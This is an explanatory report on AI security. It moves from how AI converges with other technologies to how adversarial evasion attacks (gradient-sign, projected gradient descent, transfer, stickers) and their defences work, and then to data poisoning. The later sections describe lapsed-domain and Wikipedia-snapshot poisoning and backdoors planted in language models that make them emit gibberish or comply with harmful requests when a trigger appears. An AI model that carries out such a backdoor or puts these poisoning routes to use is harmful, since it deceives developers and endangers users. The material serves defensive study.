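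Some buyers may combine AI with their other technology without choosing to. Bresnahan told the panel that suppliers were building AI into every piece of business software a company might want to buy. A company can then acquire an AI component through a routine purchase or update, and its security staff may not know it is there.

### Commercial and state pressure

Several of Dwyer and Brough's experts thought competition for revenue had driven companies to add AI, often with little regard for security. One was sure problems would emerge with Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, because companies had rushed to put AI into their products "whether it was relevant or not". Another said start-ups are so busy trying to survive that they build their core features first and find the security gaps in their third, fourth or fifth year. By then the product may already be in use in hospitals or inside people's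 bodies.

Governments also influence which technologies converge. Dwyer and Brough's participants saw state investment and restrictions on access as strong signs of which convergences would be possible. One expert divided the world into "technospheres", regions where politics, economics and culture shape which technologies people adopt, but expected a successful Chinese technology to spread everywhere eventually through imitators and local competitors. On this view, export controls can delay a convergence in a rival country but probably can't prevent it.

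There is some statistical evidence that state pressure leads firms to adopt AI. Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, collected 1,343 Chinese policies from 2016 to 2022 that mentioned AI. Many local governments offered cash subsidies or tax reductions to firms that adopted AI. Listed firms in areas with more AI policies later scored higher on an index of AI capability, which combines AI-related assets, job advertisements for AI skills and the number of times management mentions AI in annual reports. Management can mention AI more often without the firm using it more, so some of the increase may not reflect greater capability.

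### Does context matter more than capability?

Dwyer and Brough conclude that geopolitics, markets and everyday use matter at least as much as technical capability in deciding which technologies converge. Six of their participants gave the smartphone as an example. It needed faster chips and mobile networks, but it also needed subscriptions, social media and a public willing to carry a connected camera everywhere.

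This is a fair objection to any account that relies only on transformers, but it doesn't explain why AI in particular combines with so many other technologies. Space technology and hypersonics (flight at more than five times the speed of sound) are also on NATO's list of disruptive technologies, and governments spend a great deal on both. Neither appears in any of the nine pairs that Dwyer and Brough's experts named. Security specialists may have overlooked these fields, so this is only a rough test, but it suggests that official priority alone is not enough to make a technology combine with many others.

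The Chinese study is a better test because it looks at what happened after firms had responded to the pressure. Zeng and colleagues found that the results depended on how far the firm's technical field had already integrated AI, which they call domain AI readiness. If context decided everything, firms with similar AI capability should have benefited about equally from it in any field.

They measured readiness with patents. A patent can belong to several technical classes, so they counted how often each non-AI class appeared together with an AI class in a given year. They ranked the classes by this count and scored them from 1 for the top tenth down to 0.1 for the bottom tenth, with 0 for classes that never appeared with AI. A firm's readiness is the average score of its patents. For example, if 60% of a firm's patents are in a class that scores 0.9 and 40% are in one that scores 0.2, the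 firm's readiness is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

Across more than 3,000 listed firms, AI capability was associated with larger productivity gains where readiness was high. In fields with low readiness, investing in AI could worsen a firm's performance. Most of these effects were small. At the same AI capability, firms with a readiness of 1 had labour productivity only 3% of a standard deviation higher than those with a readiness of 0.

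Zeng and colleagues then separated two ways a firm's readiness can rise. The effect was about three times as large when they held a firm's mix of patents constant and let the fields around it change. They found no significant effect when only the firm's mix changed. Apparently, firms benefited when their whole field learned to use AI, but gained little by moving their own research towards it. Zeng and colleagues advise firms in unready fields to wait.

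When they used the local policies to isolate cause and effect, the estimates came out 10 to 20 times larger. They take this as a sign that their first results understated the true effects. An increase this large could also mean that the policies helped firms in ways unrelated to AI. A check on firms without AI investments found no such link, but the direction of the result is still more trustworthy than its size.

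Dwyer and Brough are therefore partly right, because subsidies and competition strongly influence which firms install a model and when. But whether the model is useful depends more on the technical state of the field. These factors are hard to separate completely, because governments and markets also influence how a field develops.

### Where AI adds little

Drug discovery shows how a field can become ready for AI. Zeng and colleagues attribute the failure of many early AI projects in the field to scattered or inaccessible biomedical data. AI became more useful once researchers had built large biological databases and improved their chemical simulations, and it helped find the antibiotic halicin. Model designs had also improved, but without the databases the models would have had little to learn from.

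In the Chinese data, readiness rose substantially in manufacturing and scientific research between 2016 and 2022, but only moderately in accommodation, sport and entertainment. Patents are a poor guide to adoption in these services, since a hotel can use a booking assistant without patenting anything.

AI also has little to offer where an exact rule already works. Encryption software must produce exactly the right output every time, so a model that is correct 99.9% of the time would break it. Similarly, one of Dwyer and Brough's experts expected AI to cause problems in operational technology because it is not trustworthy. A product may still include a model in such cases, for the commercial reasons the same expert complained about, and its owner then takes on the model's weaknesses for little benefit.

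### Why the weaknesses come with the model

In most pairings, AI changes the other technology but stays much the same itself. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) sorts patents into AI, traditional robots and AI-enhanced robots, and has no category for AI enhanced by robots. These categories are a choice, not a finding, but they match how companies build AI-enhanced robots. Companies start with a robot that follows fixed instructions and add a model that lets it adapt to its surroundings. KPMG likewise changed what its assistant could look up and did not train a new model.

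According to the theory of general-purpose technologies, improvements in one sector feed back into the core technology. With AI, this feedback is mostly revenue and data from many customers, which developers use for the next generation of models. Some pairings could also change AI more directly. Dwyer and Brough's experts expected a profound change from combining AI with quantum technologies, mainly through greater computing power. Better chips have already made far larger models possible.

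Faster or larger models still learn from examples, so they remain open to the attacks in the NIST taxonomy. A carmaker that installs a pretrained image model gets the model's decision boundaries along with its accuracy, as does every other company that uses the same model. Encrypting the camera's connection and restricting access to the braking software don't change those boundaries, so a few stickers on a road sign may still be enough to make the model misclassify the sign.

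## How does model evasion work?

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model alone and changes its input until the model's score crosses a decision boundary and its answer changes. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate a suitable change directly. An attacker without one can often find a suitable change by trial and error, or by practising on a similar model. Some defences help, but the best defended model on the main public leaderboard still misclassifies about a quarter of its test images under attack.

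### Why many small changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose a classifier takes greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, so it has 10,000 inputs, each a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the classifier labels an image "stop sign" if the score is above zero. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, which is hard to see because it is only about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

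To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0002, but all of them push the same way:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

A picture that scored 1.5 now scores −0.5, and the classifier no longer reports a stop sign.

Random changes of the same size barely change the score. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets darker or brighter, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out. The net change is typically √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02, a hundredth of the deliberate shift. An engineer who tests the classifier on slightly noisy pictures would therefore conclude it is stable.

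*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) generalizes this. With *n* inputs, an average weight of size *m* and a limit of ε on the change to each input, an attacker can move the score by up to ε*mn*. Random changes move it by roughly ε*m*√*n*, so the attacker's advantage over chance grows with the number of inputs. The two-input sign camera described earlier is much harder to fool. It gave the clean stop sign a score of 2.0, and an attacker would have to lower both redness and octagon match by 0.4 to bring that to zero, leaving something that barely looks like a stop sign.

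Real networks show the same contrast. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered pictures of handwritten digits until a small network got every one wrong. The average distortion was 0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of 0.1, about 1.7 times as large, caused the same network no errors.

### Following the gradient

A neural network has no single list of weights to read off, but an attacker can calculate something similar for any one picture. During training, software works out how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. These numbers are the gradient. The same calculation can show how the loss would change if each *pixel* changed slightly, and this is what Goodfellow and colleagues used in their fast gradient sign method:

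*x*′ = *x* + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to *x*)

Here *x* is the original picture and *x*′ is the altered one. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss. This is the worst possible change for a linear classifier, but only an approximation of it for a network, because the gradient changes as the picture does.

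The approximation is often good enough. Goodfellow and colleagues changed one network's answer on a photograph with an ε of 0.007, the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record. On handwritten digits, with a much larger ε of 0.25, another network misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures and was on average 97.6% confident in its wrong answers. But making the single step larger doesn't always help much. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives an error rate of around 63–69% for limits anywhere from 2 to 32 brightness levels. The larger limits presumably helped so little because the gradient at the original picture is a poor guide to what happens that far away.

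The remedy is to take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. This is projected gradient descent:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α × sign(gradient of the loss at *x*ₜ))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. With a limit of 8 and steps of 2, a pixel with a brightness of 100 reaches 108 after four upward steps. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step takes the pixel down to 106.

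In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) compared the two methods on a network they had trained to resist attack. The network's accuracy was 56.1% against one large step, 50.0% against seven small steps, and 45.8% against 20. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual pictures and kept reaching almost the same loss. From this they conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better.

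An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer reverses the procedure and lowers the loss for that answer. Szegedy and colleagues did this with AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, and got it to label a series of altered photographs "ostrich".

### A short history

People who send spam were rewording messages to get past learned filters years before anyone attacked a deep network. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) credits the 2013 work of Szegedy and colleagues as the first attack on deep image classifiers. They also coined the term "adversarial example". Their method searched for the smallest change *r* that would produce a chosen label, by minimising

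*c* × |*r*| + loss(*x* + *r*, chosen label)

and adjusting *c* until the change was as small as it could be while still fooling the network. This took a long calculation for every picture. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it a year later with a single step, which made adversarial examples cheap enough to use in training. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues treated attack and defence as two halves of one mathematical problem, and the training method they built on it is the ancestor of most of the defended models on today's leaderboards.

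### Attacks without a copy of the model

A black-box attacker can't calculate gradients but can estimate them. The attacker slightly raises one colour value in one pixel and records the model's score, then slightly lowers the original value, records the score again and takes the difference between the two scores. Each pixel has three colour values, and each value takes two queries, so estimating one gradient takes 6,144 queries for a 32 by 32 colour image and 301,056 for the 224 by 224 images that many ImageNet models use.

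Random or evolutionary search usually needs fewer queries. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched over 130 numbers that control an image generator. Each round tried 22 images and adjusted the numbers towards the better ones, for at most 500 rounds, or about 11,000 images. They were looking for pictures on which two models disagree, but they point out that the procedure would also work on a model behind a commercial interface if it returns probabilities. If the interface returns only a label, the attacker can start from a picture that already gets the wrong answer and gradually change it towards the picture they want misclassified, checking that the answer stays wrong.

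The other approach is transfer. The attacker trains a substitute model, either on similar data or on answers collected from the target, attacks the substitute with full knowledge of its parameters, and then tries the results on the target. This can work because models often make the same mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples made to fool one network also fooled networks with other designs, and even networks trained on different pictures. The share of examples that transferred ranged from 2% to 87% across the six models they compared for classifying digits.

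Adversarial examples made on a substitute model work much better when the substitute closely resembles the target. The defended network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of ordinary pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 64.2% on adversarial examples from a separately trained network with the same design and defence, but only to 86.0% on those from an undefended network of the same design. Reuse of foundation models may make these attacks easier, since an attacker can practise on a nearly exact copy of a product built on a freely downloadable model.

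### One change for many pictures

In the linear example, the same pattern of darker and brighter pixels lowers every picture's score by 2, so the attacker can calculate it once and add it to any picture. With a neural network, the best pattern differs from picture to picture, but the attacker can still look for a single pattern that raises the average loss over a large collection. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2017 that such patterns, called universal perturbations, fool several common image classifiers on most pictures.

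Physical attacks are harder because the attacker controls an object, not the pixels that reach the model. The object has to fool the model from different distances and angles and in different light. Attackers simulate these conditions by applying random rotations, sizes and brightness levels to the altered picture, then use the average gradient across these versions to adjust the picture.

A sticker covers a small part of the view but can change that part a lot. In the linear example, a sticker of 20 by 20 pixels covers 4% of the picture. If it shifts each of its 400 pixels by 0.5 in the right direction, the score moves by 400 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 2, as much as the invisible change to all 10,000 pixels. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames that fooled face-recognition models, and other researchers have put stickers on road signs to fool vehicle cameras.

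### Why are trained models vulnerable?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train, and a linear model with enough inputs is bound to be vulnerable. Their evidence was that simple linear classifiers are vulnerable too, and that a one-step attack derived from the linear argument works on deep networks. This explanation was simpler than that of Szegedy and colleagues, who had thought of adversarial examples as rare "pockets" that random sampling would almost never hit.

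*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this the "currently generally accepted" explanation and proposed a rival, in which a decision boundary can tilt so that it runs very close to the training pictures. For instance, if the corner pixels are almost always black, their weights barely affect accuracy in training, so those weights can end up large. An attacker can then change the model's output by brightening the corners.

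The strict version of the linear explanation, that a network is exactly linear around each picture, failed a direct test. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the regions between a picture and its adversarial version. The two lay in different regions, and the gradient-sign direction crossed significantly more regions than a random direction did. This is weaker evidence against the general idea that many small changes add up, because the network's error can still rise along most of the path even if the rate changes from region to region.

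A later explanation is that models learn faint patterns in pictures that do predict the right label but that people don't notice or use. Training that rewards only accuracy does not prevent a model from relying on them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea in 2019. They altered pictures so that a model misclassified them, for example mistaking a dog for a cat. They then labelled the pictures with the model's wrong answers and trained a new model on these pictures alone. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new model recognised unaltered pictures far better than chance. The shared use of faint patterns would also explain transfer, since separately trained models can learn the same ones. This explanation is compatible with the earlier account of how small changes add up to a large shift in the score, and it adds a reason why the model gives weight to such faint patterns.

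Training a model to resist small changes does not necessarily make it use the same features as people. Reznik and colleagues tested four such models with 1,008 generated pictures, each designed so that two of the models gave different answers, and asked 60 people to choose between those answers. Each model matched the human choices about half the time (48.6–51.3%), but the average had to be close to 50% because a person's choice could match only one of the two models. A comparison with 17 other robust models, not used to make the pictures, is more informative. Those models matched the human choices 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

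### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is to train the model on adversarial examples with the correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, *y* for the correct label, L for the loss and δ for any change within the limit. The inner maximum is the attack. For each training picture, the software runs projected gradient descent to find a bad δ, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered picture. With seven attack steps per picture, this takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

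The attack used in training has to be strong. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on one-step examples and cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that when larger changes to the picture were allowed, networks trained this way learned to handle only the one-step attack and had no resistance to the repeated attack. The network also has to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks against the repeated attack, those networks assigned every picture to the same class.

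Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. The main test for this is CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 95.2% on it with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it scored 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under their hardest attack.

Later work has reduced this loss of accuracy but not eliminated it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. When matched with ordinary models of exactly the same design, the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, and 14.0 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, though only ten models could be included in the CIFAR-100 comparison.

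### Transformed inputs and hidden gradients

A defence that takes less work is to clean up the picture before it reaches the model, for example by compressing it, blurring it or reducing the number of colours. Suppose the linear classifier's designers round each pixel to one of eight grey levels. Rounding removes most changes of 0.02. It also makes the gradient zero, because a very small change to a pixel has no effect on the rounded value. The sign of zero is zero, so the gradient-sign attack returns the picture unchanged and the defence looks perfect.

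Rounding the brightness values to eight levels gives no protection against an attacker who knows about it. The levels are 1/7, or about 0.14, apart. If the original values are spread evenly, a change of 0.02 pushes about 14% of the pixels to the next level, and each of those pixels changes by the full 0.14. The score therefore still moves by about 2. To find the right direction, the attacker calculates the gradient as if there were no rounding.

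Researchers have broken many defences by designing new attacks. For example, defensive distillation trains a network in two stages and leaves it with gradients that earlier attacks could not use. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed attacks that showed the method "provides only limited value". In 2018 they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

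RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models, lists similar cases. Its standard test is AutoAttack, an automated set of four attacks. One CIFAR-10 model kept 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 64.20% when the evaluators added examples transferred from the model it was based on. Another fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after repeated runs of an attack that uses only queries. Attackers with less information should not do better than attackers with more, so results like these suggest that a defence is hiding its gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated robustness-testing system, checks for this discrepancy before its main tests.

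### Detecting altered inputs

A detector tries to recognise adversarial examples and reject them. This may work against careless attackers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes complaints that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect.

A better-informed attacker targets the detector along with the model. Most detectors calculate a score, so the attacker adds that score to the loss and looks for a change that fools both at once. Carlini and Wagner got past ten published detection methods in 2017. Detection still makes the attacker's task harder, since fewer changes fool both, and it is most useful when the attacker doesn't know how the detector works.

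### Randomised smoothing

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies all of them and reports the most frequent answer. A small change to the original picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps with the old one, and the share of copies that get each answer can change only so much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the reported answer can't change as long as the alteration is shorter than

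*R* = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ is the share of copies that get the most frequent answer, and *p*₂ the share that get the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1,

*R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

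The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The attack on the linear classifier changed 10,000 pixels by 0.02 each, which gives a length of 2, so this guarantee would not cover it. An alteration of length 0.64 spread evenly over all the pixels changes each one by only 0.0064, less than two brightness steps.

Extending the guarantee takes much more computation. To reach a length of 2 with the same noise, 99.997% of the noisy copies would have to get the same answer. To establish that with 99.9% confidence, the system would have to classify about 218,000 copies of one picture and get the same answer every time. More noise would also increase *R*, but it makes the picture harder to recognise. The guarantee is also only that the answer stays the same, even if it was wrong to begin with.

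Other methods instead prove robustness to attacks that change each pixel by no more than a set limit, but the resulting models are much less accurate on ordinary pictures. One CIFAR-10 model listed on RobustBench has 32.24% provable accuracy under such attacks, but it classifies only 44.73% of ordinary pictures correctly.

### How robust are the best models?

The table shows the leading robust models as of 2026. The two figures for the robust CIFAR-10 model come from RobustBench, and the rest come from Bunzel. "Under attack" is the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly when the attacker may change each pixel by up to the limit.

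| Test | Limit, in steps of 255 | Robust model, ordinary pictures | Robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

An undefended model on the same CIFAR-10 leaderboard scores 94.78% on ordinary images and 0% under attack. The 2017 network from Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under attack. The current leader scores almost 30 points higher, but it needed 300 million extra synthetic images. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere.

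The last two figures under attack, both from models that use a technique called MeanSparse, may be a little too high. On CIFAR-10, a MeanSparse model scored 75.28% in the standard test, but an attack adapted to the technique lowered its score to 73.10%.

Even 73.71% is a weak result for security. The model misclassifies about 6% of the pictures without any attack, and an attacker can flip a further 20%. Attackers can often choose which picture to use. With ten to choose from, they have about an 89% chance of being able to flip at least one, if the pictures are independent.

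The defence also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, which makes it hard to justify by average error rate alone. Suppose the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets every attacked picture wrong. The best robust model would make fewer errors overall only if more than about 7% of inputs were attacks, and few products face nearly that many. But this calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, while an attacker will choose the harmful ones.

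### What the permitted changes leave out

Limits on pixel changes are easy to define and calculate with, but they poorly describe what a real attacker can do. A sticker or a slight movement of the camera breaks the limit. If a picture has black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by the full 255 steps, though a person would see the same stripes. Staying within a limit also doesn't guarantee that a picture keeps its meaning. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn every picture plain grey.

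A model that is robust to one kind of input change is often not robust to another. RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models by how well they resist changes with a limit on each pixel. Auto-ART takes ten of these models and also tests them with limits on the total change across all pixels and on the change's Euclidean length. One of its main claims is that this reveals worst-case failures that a single kind of test misses. RobustBench also has separate rankings for changes of limited Euclidean length and for common image corruptions.

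An attacker may not need to hide the change from people. Nobody looks at most of the images that an automatic system processes, and someone who notices an odd sticker on a sign may take it for graffiti. The changes an attacker can make also depend on the type of input. In text, an attacker has to swap words or letters, because these can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. To get malware past a learned detector, an attacker can add any amount of harmless data to the file, as long as the program still runs.

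## How does data poisoning work, and how much poisoned data does it take?

Attackers poison data by planting or altering examples that a model learns from, so that the trained model has a fault they chose. The amount of poisoned data they need depends mostly on the fault. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, needed only 250 planted documents to make language models of very different sizes produce gibberish after a certain phrase. When Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a harmful command instead, the attack failed with 250 documents and succeeded most often with about 500,000.

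### What poisoning can do to a model

The survey *Edge Learning for 6G-enabled Internet of Things* (2023) divides data poisoning into availability attacks and integrity attacks. An availability attack makes the model worse in general, so its developers will probably notice when they test it.

Attacks on integrity are harder to notice because the model still works well on most inputs. A targeted attack makes the model give a wrong answer to anyone who supplies an input the attacker has picked, such as one photograph or a question about one drug. A backdoor changes the output only when the input contains a trigger, such as a yellow square on a stop sign or an odd phrase in a text. Developers rarely find a backdoor by measuring accuracy because their test data almost never contain the trigger.

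### A small example

Suppose a monitoring system learns the normal temperature of a machine by averaging 1,000 readings, and the average is 50 degrees. An attacker adds 50 false readings of 71. The system now learns

(1,000 × 50 + 50 × 71) ÷ 1,050 = 51.0

The false readings make up 4.8% of the total and are 21 degrees too high, so they raise the average by 1.0 degree (4.8% of 21). With only ten false readings, the attacker would have to set them at 151 degrees to get the same effect. A simple range check might reject 151 but would probably accept 71.

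The median, the middle value when all the readings are in order, hardly changes. Adding 50 false readings at the top shifts the middle by 25 places. If the genuine readings are spread evenly between 48 and 52, that raises the median from 50 to 50.1. The median would still be 50.1 if each false reading were 7,100 instead of 71, while the mean would jump to 386. The median only becomes useless when about half of all the readings are false.

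In general, poisoning is one optimisation problem wrapped around another:

attacker: choose the poison *P* to maximise G(θ\*)

trainer: θ\* = the θ that minimises the average of L(θ, *x*, *y*) over *D* and *P* together

Here *D* is the clean data, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and G a measure of how well the trained model serves the attacker's goal. In the temperature example, θ is the learned normal temperature and L is the squared distance from each reading. The mean minimises the total of these distances. The attacker wants θ\* to be as high as possible. If the attacker can add only 50 readings and the range check rejects anything above 71, the best choice is to set all 50 to 71.

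Nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly for a neural network, because testing each candidate *P* means training a whole model. Attackers can approximate the solution with smaller models. They can also skip the calculation and write many examples of the behaviour they want, as Souly and Hu and their colleagues did.

Adversarial training, the defence against evasion, nests the attacker's problem inside the training problem, the reverse of the order in poisoning. A poisoner has to commit to an attack before training begins. The defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model, as Souly and colleagues point out.

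### Public web data

Large image collections such as LAION-400M are often lists of web addresses with captions, and each user must download the images from those addresses. If a website's owner lets its domain name lapse, anyone can buy the name and put different images at the old addresses.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calculates that, for $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The researchers bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and recorded who requested the missing images. During that period, more than 800 downloads of the datasets were open to poisoning.

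Carlini and colleagues also tested the effect of poisoning on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the collection, and trained a model on the altered data. The model then gave a chosen image the wrong label in 60% of attempts. In another test, a safety filter classed a chosen image as unsafe in more than 90% of attempts. Both are targeted attacks without a trigger. They also searched two datasets for signs that anyone had already used lapsed domains to poison data, and found none.

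Attackers can also poison Wikipedia, even though volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, because developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia rather than the live pages. The software that makes a snapshot visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied. The false text then stays in the snapshot even after a volunteer corrects the page. According to Souly and colleagues, earlier work estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical public training set for language models.

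### Labels, feedback and downloaded models

Developers also often hire contractors to write or label examples for fine-tuning, and an attacker could get a job as one. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practicality of this attack less than that of web poisoning. Attackers can also poison user feedback, because many developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. An attacker can give bad answers high ratings whenever a trigger is present, and researchers have built backdoors this way in experiments.

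An attacker can also publish a finished model with a fault already in it. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that research groups tend to share the parameters of models they have trained to read medical records. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false medical facts into a language model by altering 1.1% of its parameters, and its performance on other biomedical tasks did not noticeably decline. They tested 1,025 such facts. This is strictly model tampering, not data poisoning, but a hospital that downloads the model faces the same problem.

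### Device updates in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train one shared model. A server sends out the current model, each device trains it further on its own data, and the server averages the parameters that come back. A malicious device can train on false data or make up its parameters. The server can't check the raw data because they never leave the device.

In *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Edge Learning for Digital Twin 6G-enabled IoTs*, Ferrag, Kantarci and colleagues (2023) studied this threat for future 6G mobile networks, which operators may manage with digital twins. They trained an intrusion detector to classify traffic as normal or as one of 14 kinds of attack. Malicious devices labelled normal traffic as attacks. The traffic came from an existing dataset recorded on an IoT test network, so the experiment involved neither a 6G network nor a working digital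 twin.

In the headline result, the detector's accuracy fell from 94.18% to 30.04% in a test where each device had a different mix of traffic. It took seven malicious devices out of ten to cause that drop. The table shows the detector's accuracy in the last five of ten training rounds.

| Round | No malicious devices | 3 of 10 malicious | 7 of 10 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94.12% | 94.11% | 17.20% |
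| 7 | 94.12% | 93.34% | 93.53% |
| 8 | 94.16% | 94.04% | 75.73% |
| 9 | 94.17% | 93.70% | 93.99% |
| 10 | 94.18% | 94.00% | 30.04% |

With seven malicious devices, accuracy swung up and down, and the attack would have seemed to do almost nothing if training had stopped one round earlier. Three malicious devices caused temporary drops in accuracy but no lasting harm. When all the devices had a similar mix of traffic, accuracy fell to 17.09% in the fifth round and 20.91% in the ninth, then ended at 94.33%. The experiment is better evidence that plain averaging is unstable than that a few malicious devices can permanently ruin a model. An attacker with seven of the ten devices also controls most of the network, and could presumably do worse things than mislabel traffic.

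### Does the share or the number of documents matter?

Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that a poisoner must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. This would make larger models harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. For a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

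Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested the assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half the models got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, got half or double that. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. Each document began with a snippet of ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

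The researchers tested the backdoor by measuring how much the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output, which is high when each token is hard to predict from those before it. A rise of 50 meant noticeable gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size by the end of training, even though those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

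The researchers chose gibberish, a mild fault, partly because they could measure it during training. In smaller experiments, they planted other behaviour. A model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. They also fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

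*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a similar threshold for making models comply with harmful requests. About 50 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When a harmful request included the trigger, the models nearly always replied "Sure", and in 60–80% of cases they went on to give harmful content. Harmful content is worse than gibberish, but the attacker needs access to fine-tuning data, which developers usually keep private.

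The temperature example suggests why a fixed number of poisoned documents might be enough. Every genuine reading pulls the average back towards 50, so adding clean data weakens the attack. But a rare trigger phrase appears in no clean document, so the model can't learn from ordinary text that the phrase should not lead to gibberish, however much of that text there is. If this explanation is right, the poisoned share of the data should still matter for attacks that compete with clean data. Consistent with this, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) treats the general loss of quality in a poisoned model as a function of the poisoned share.

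### False medical facts

Medical misinformation can poison a model without a trigger, but it has to compete with accurate text in the training data. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang, Alyakin et al., 2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public training dataset. The researchers planted misinformation about some medical topics and left others unchanged for comparison. Even a small amount of it produced models that could endanger patients.

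Some medical topics may be easier to poison than others. Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile and found that those related to depression, strokes and blood pressure appeared most often, while the names of specific drugs were among the rarest. If a drug is rarely mentioned, there are fewer accurate documents to offset a false claim about it. Although most of the medical terms came from PubMed, a database of research papers, poison elsewhere in The Pile could still make up a large part of a model's training text about an obscure drug.

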